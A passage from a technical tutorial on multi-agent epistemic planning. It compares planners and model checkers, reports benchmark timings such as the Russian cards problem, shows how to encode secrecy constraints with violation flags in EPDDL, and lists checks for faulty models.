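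The planner has only a final goal. It can also find branching plans made up of uniform strategies, but it assumes that everyone cooperates. Bolander still works on this idea. Hu (2026) announced Bolander's invited talk on "Implicitly Coordinating Agents" in *PR-BGI Workshop at ICAPS 2026*.

### Model checkers

MOCHA, which van der Hoek and Wooldridge used in 2002, supports only ATL. Among later tools, ATL\*AS supports ATL\*, MCMAS and MCK support operators for knowledge as well as time, and STV searches for strategies under partial information.

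To use one of these tools for a DEL problem, we can first compute the graph of epistemic models and label the positions where *goal* or *bad* is true. The graph for the two-bit game with public actions has ten positions. The labels already contain the result of every product update, so even MOCHA can check ⟨⟨c⟩⟩G ¬bad on this graph.

If the model describes only the facts and messages, the model checker has to compute what e knows. The result can be wrong if the tool uses only e's current state. Suppose her state contains only the latest message. After the masked announcement and the publication of q, the tool compares all situations in which she has just heard "q is true". In some of them p is false, so the tool reports that she doesn't know the code, although the two messages together reveal it. To prevent this error, either her state must contain every message she has heard, or the tool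 must evaluate knowledge with perfect recall.

| Tool | Condition on the whole path | Acting agents with partial information | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| plank's planner | no | no strategies | action sequence |
| deep | no | no strategies | action sequence |
| Planner of Engesser and colleagues | no | yes, if they cooperate | sequence or branching plan |
| MOCHA | yes | no | yes or no |

### Measured running times

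Briglia and colleagues tested whether machine learning can speed up the search. They trained a graph neural network to estimate how many steps separate an epistemic model from the nearest goal. Their planner first expands the models with the lowest total of steps already taken plus estimated steps remaining. They compared it with breadth-first search on 66 test problems, with a limit of 600 seconds per problem.

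| Method | Problems solved | Models expanded | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned estimate | 59 of 66 | 64 | 1.0 s |
| Breadth-first search | 61 of 66 | 242 | 0.9 s |

The last two columns are averages over the middle half of the results. The learned estimate reduced the number of models by almost three quarters but saved no time. In another comparison, Briglia and colleagues trained the network on two families of problems and tested it on a wider set. Both methods solved 55 of 59 problems, but the one with the learned estimate took about three times as long. They attribute the slower speed to their implementation, which evaluates models one at a time instead of in batches, and present the method as a proof of concept.

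The network learns the distance to a goal, so it may rate a model highly even if every short route from it leaks the code. The researchers also removed training examples from which the planner had found no goal, so the network wasn't trained on traps, such as publishing the pad when c can't reset. If the planner discards bad states, these weaknesses can make it slower but can't make it return an unsafe plan.

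The longer version of the paper, *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* (2025), gives running times for individual problems. In the Assemble series, the planner expanded 14 models in every problem it solved and always found a five-step plan. With the researchers' preferred encoding, the lowest-numbered problem took 0.3 seconds, B7 took 5, B8 took 26 and B9 took 297, and the planner ran out of time on B10. The number of expanded models didn't change, so the growth must come from the work on each model, which a count of expanded models doesn't measure.

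Engesser and colleagues tried the Russian cards problem, in which Alice and Bob each hold three of seven cards and Eve holds one. Alice and Bob must tell each other their hands through public announcements without revealing to Eve who holds any of their cards. There are 140 possible deals. The researchers fixed Alice's hand as 0, 1 and 2. They required her to announce five possible hands, including her own, and Bob to announce Eve's card afterwards.

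Alice then had 46,376 possible announcements and Bob had seven. The planner needed about two hours and 600 MB of memory. In its solution, Alice says that her hand is 012, 034, 156, 236 or 245. Bob can rule out every hand except the true one, because each of the others contains at least one of his cards. Eve can rule out only two of the five, and she can't tell from the remaining three who holds any card other than her own.

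The planner checked secrecy only as part of the final goal, which is enough here because both steps are public announcements.

Their other experiment involved passing a letter through a network to its addressee, with 100 random networks for each setting. When the sender told each carrier who the addressee was, the planner took 5 seconds on average for 50 agents. When carriers could only check whether the letter was for them, it took 39 seconds for 30 agents, because the letter may have to visit everyone. The models in both versions stayed small, with at most one world per possible addressee. Planning time grew exponentially with the length of the plan.

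### Using a planner that accepts only a final goal

We can build the constraint into the model with a *violation flag*, the monitoring fact b from earlier. In EPDDL, updating it takes one conditional effect in every event:

`(when ([Kw. e] (p)) (b))`

Since b records only earlier states, the goal formula is again goal ∧ ¬bad ∧ ¬b. The effect contains a knowledge operator, which EPDDL allows but a given planner may not support.

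If *bad* mentions only facts, such as "the door is open", adding the flag keeps propositional actions propositional. If it mentions knowledge, we also need facts that record what e has heard. Two are enough for the four-world example: h_m, which means that c has made the masked announcement since the last reset, and h_q, which means that somebody has published the pad. The flag v then needs the following effects.

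| Action | Additional effects |
|---|---|
| Read p aloud | v := ⊤ |
| Masked announcement | h_m := ⊤ and v := v ∨ h_q |
| Publish q | h_q := ⊤ and v := v ∨ h_m |
| Do nothing | none |
| Reset | h_m := ⊥ |

All three facts start false. This version of the flag v already covers the state after each event, so the goal is Kw_a p ∧ ¬v. The flag works because h_m and h_q determine everything e knows about the bits until the first violation. In the eight-world variant, e may already hold the pad, so the masked announcement would need the update v := v ∨ h_q ∨ r instead.

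For propositional actions and a bad state of depth 1, there is also a mechanical method. For each valuation, we add the fact "e considers this valuation possible", which every event updates as in the powerset construction. The new values depend only on the event and the old facts, so the actions stay propositional. This adds 2^m facts for m original ones, and another 2^m for each other agent whose knowledge appears in *bad*.

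If the planner can't use any of these versions, we can filter its plans with plank's plan checker. A plan with n steps has n + 1 beginnings, including the empty plan and the whole plan. We check each one as a plan for the goal ¬bad, and the whole plan is safe if they all pass. "Read p aloud, then reset" fails the second check, which tests "Read p aloud" by itself.

To get another plan after a failure, we can add facts that record how much of the rejected beginning the new plan has repeated, and add a goal condition that it not repeat the whole beginning. These facts depend only on which events have occurred, so the actions remain propositional. If a safe plan exists and the planner always returns a shortest plan, repeating this process eventually finds a safe one, because there are only finitely many unsafe beginnings no longer than that safe plan. This may take many rounds, and if no safe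 plan exists, the process may never stop.

Asking the planner once for all its plans and then filtering them can miss safe plans. Like many planners, deep drops any model it has already reached, so it may keep an unsafe history and drop a safe one that leads to the same model. If we can change the planner's source code, the best place to test for safety is inside the search, before the planner compares the new model with earlier ones.

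### Checks before trusting a result

A "safe" result is reliable only if the model is accurate, because a tool can give a correct answer about a faulty model. Running the tool on small variations of the model can reveal several common faults.

**A bad state is missing from the list.** Suppose the modeller lists K_e p as bad instead of Kw_e p. The planner correctly rejects reading the code aloud in world 11, but accepts it in world 01, where c says "p is false" and e learns the code. The symptom is an answer that changes with the value of the code, which should not affect it. It helps to run the planner on all four initial worlds and to keep a list of plans that must fail, such as "read p aloud, then reset" and "masked announcement, then publish q".

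**An observer perceives too little.** Suppose the model treats the masked announcement as a private message that e doesn't notice. If c wants a to know the code and e to know the pad, the planner accepts "masked announcement, then publish q", which in reality gives e both bits. We can find the fault by printing the worlds that e considers possible after each action. The announcement reduces them from four to two in the correct model, but leaves all four in the faulty one.

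EPDDL's defaults can hide this mistake. An action can assign a default observer type to every agent the modeller hasn't listed. If that type is "oblivious", a forgotten eavesdropper notices nothing in the model. Without a default, the type checker rejects an action that leaves out an agent. The default for the initial model is similarly risky because it makes e ignorant of the pad unless the modeller specifies otherwise.

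Observers may also learn from patterns. *Beyond Static Assumptions* (Hu, Li and Xu, 2026) presents a planning model in which agents use past observations to predict how variables change. An eavesdropper with this ability might guess a new code from earlier ones. The DEL model of reset excludes this possibility.

**An environment action is missing.** In the game with c's four public actions, the environment can publish q or do nothing. If we leave "publish q" out of the model, the results change as follows.

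| Position | Can c stay safe for ever? Full model | Without "publish q" | Can c also reach the goal? Full model | Without "publish q" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, either to move | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Masked, either to move | no | yes | no | yes |
| Pad, either to move | yes | yes | no | no |

The reduced model makes the masked announcement look permanently safe. The backward computation reveals the problem, because it starts with the four bad positions and adds none. In this model, the environment can't force a bad state from any other position, so c's strategy never has to account for the environment. That may be right for a harmless environment, but here somebody else holds the pad and could publish it. For every piece of information that an outsider has, we should add an action that publishes it and run the analysis again.

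**Doing nothing satisfies the constraint.** In this case, a planner returns the empty plan, which the competition format writes as an empty list, not as "null". In a game, there is a winning strategy in which c never acts. We can test for this by removing all of c's actions except "do nothing" and checking whether the objective still holds. It also helps to run the planner with *bad* as the goal. If an exhaustive search finds no plan, no sequence of the available actions can violate the constraint, and the model is probably missing an action or an observer's perception.

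**A bounded search can fail even when a safe plan exists.** A planner that stops after one step finds no safe way for c to tell a the code and e the pad, but publishing q and then resetting p works in two steps. Time limits cause the same problem. In one family of twelve test problems, Briglia and colleagues solved eight with the learned estimate and ten with breadth-first search, so at least two of the four problems the learned method missed had solutions.

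The search was incomplete if unexplored models remain when it stops, or if raising the limit changes the answer. The solver PLATO, described on the DAEDALUS project page, can try plans of increasing length. To prove from its failures that no safe plan exists, we also need an upper bound on the length of a shortest safe plan. With c's five actions, the powerset automaton for the four-world example has eight states that aren't bad. A shortest safe plan never visits any of them twice, so if a search has tried every plan of up to seven steps without success, no safe plan exists.
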